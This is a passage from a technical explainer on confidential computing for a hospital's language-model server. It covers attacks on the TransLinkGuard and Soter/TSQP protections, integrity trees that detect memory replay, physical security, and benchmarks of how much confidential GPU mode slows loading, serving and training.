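| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so at this speed an attacker would need about 34 hours to recover one secret order in every layer. The attack program used only one processor thread and could run faster. The copy of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with the original's 18, because it no longer had to go through the TEE.

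Preparing more masks only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and the TEE can hold only a limited number of them. Mixing a random subset of the masks each time does not help either, because the mixtures stay within the same small space.

A related attack defeated Soter and TSQP, which check the GPU's results by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real data. These test inputs are also mixtures of a few prepared ones, so the attacker can recognise them, return the correct answers for them and falsify the other results.

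The mathematics is convincing, but Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the protocols rather than complete products. The version of TransLinkGuard they attacked used masks prepared in advance, which they argue it would need to run large models at a usable speed. The attack would fail against new, truly random masks.

Even without this flaw, TransLinkGuard would be the wrong tool for the hospital. It is designed to protect the weights from the device's owner. It leaves several intermediate results unmasked on the GPU, so it does not guarantee that patients' notes stay secret.

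### Memory that detects old data

Intel's SGX on PCs resisted attacks based on repeated ciphertexts and old data, the two weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit. In this design, the processor gives each block of memory a version number, increases it with every write, and uses it in the encryption. Writing the same value again then produces a different ciphertext, which makes a dictionary of ciphertexts useless.

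The version numbers also need protection, because an attacker could restore an old block together with its old number. The processor arranges the numbers in a tree. Each group of numbers has a check value that depends on a number one level higher, and the top of the tree stays inside the processor. If DDRop dropped the write that changed a patient's dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, the processor would detect that the old block no longer matched the tree.

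This takes space and time. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte check value, 140 GB of weights would need another 35 GB of memory. If each node in the tree had eight children, the tree would have 11 levels, and a read could require checks at several of them. Processors can keep the upper levels in their caches, but running a large model involves reading far more memory than a cache can hold.

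The overhead of an integrity tree is a bigger problem for accelerators because their speed depends on fast memory. Volos and colleagues rejected such a tree for Graviton because it would significantly reduce the capacity and bandwidth of device memory. They instead relied on memory inside the GPU's package, as the H100 does.

A GPU server might not need the tree for all of its main memory. Once the weights are on the GPU, the CVM mainly has to protect its own software, its keys and the prompts in progress, which take up much less space. A processor could in principle use the tree for a few gigabytes and protect the rest as it does now. Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP currently offers this option.

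### Patches and locked doors

Until such hardware exists, physical security is needed as well as patches, because patches can block the software attacks on AMD's processors but cannot stop an interposer from collecting repeated ciphertexts.

Guards, locked racks and inspections of the memory slots can stop an interposer, but they don't protect against a flaw in the hypervisor or the PSP. They also work only if the people who run the building are honest, which no repair to attestation can prove.

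The hospital could also buy the server and keep it on its own premises. It would no longer need to trust a cloud company's staff, but its own administrators would have the same powers over the host, and it would have to install the patches itself. Confidential GPU mode would still be useful as a second barrier against an intruder who gained root.

### How much confidential mode slows a GPU

These defences help only if people leave them on, which depends partly on speed. Published slowdowns for confidential GPUs range from almost nothing to about half. The GPU's calculations take almost the same time with confidential mode on or off. The extra time goes into moving data, sending commands and exchanging results between GPUs, so tasks that do more of these slow down more.

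Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements on Blackwell. They may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine with the same disks, and they also report the bad results. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* and Chrapek and colleagues provide figures for the H100. The losses in the table are reductions in throughput unless it states otherwise:

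| Task | GPUs | Model and setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between models | 1 H100 | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 31–41% |
| Answering requests | H100 | Llama 2, loss shrinks with larger batches and inputs | 4–8% |
| Answering requests | 1 B200 | Qwen3.5-9B on standard vLLM, batch of 8 | 33% |
| Answering requests | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
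| Answering requests | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B (compressed) on modified SGLang, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Short answers (256 tokens) | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 14% |
| Long answers (2,048 tokens) | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Long answers (2,048 tokens) | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Model with 41 billion parameters | Steps take 13% longer |
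| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Model with 41 billion parameters | Steps take 24% longer |

SGLang is a program for serving language models, like vLLM.

Confidential mode slows **loading a model** the most, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe link. In the H100 test, a single GPU repeatedly swapped models to answer a mixed stream of requests. With a 40-second limit per request, it finished 50% on time in confidential mode and 70% without it. With an 80-second limit, both figures were above 90%.

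On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads does not help. They report transfer speeds of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. The hospital's 140 GB model would fit on one B200, but copying it there would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of just under 3. The delay would matter for a service that starts a new GPU whenever demand rises, but hardly at all for a server that loads the model once and runs for weeks.

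**Sending commands** takes longer in confidential mode, which slows text generation. Each command from the CPU to start a computation on a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. vLLM sent about 185 of these commands for each round of tokens, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a test program, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Larger batches also help, because each round of commands then produces tokens for more users.

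**Returning each token to the CPU** caused the large loss on standard SGLang. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while it sends back the last one, but in confidential mode the copy through the bounce buffer forced it to wait. Asad and Grunseid restored the overlap by moving this copy to a separate CPU thread. With this change, a 72-billion-parameter model lost a median of 1.2% over ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

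**Encrypting traffic between GPUs** causes a slowdown that is harder to fix in software. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small messages. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest with a long prompt and a short answer. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 and kept 94% of the speed. Training slows down more than most well-configured serving because it exchanges large amounts of data at every step. Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode avoid this slowdown, but only because they leave NVLink traffic unencrypted.

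Trusted I/O should reduce the first of these costs and the delay in returning tokens, because it removes the bounce buffer. It could also let a network card exchange data directly with a GPU inside the protected area. Confidential mode currently blocks such transfers, which makes it harder to spread a model over several servers. Trusted I/O would not speed up encrypted NVLink.

The hospital would get the best speed by running its model on a single B200 with software that includes these changes. The result for the 72-billion-parameter model suggests that ordinary use would slow by a few percent at most, although that model was compressed and the hospital's is not. The doctor would probably not notice the slightly longer wait for a summary of long patient notes.
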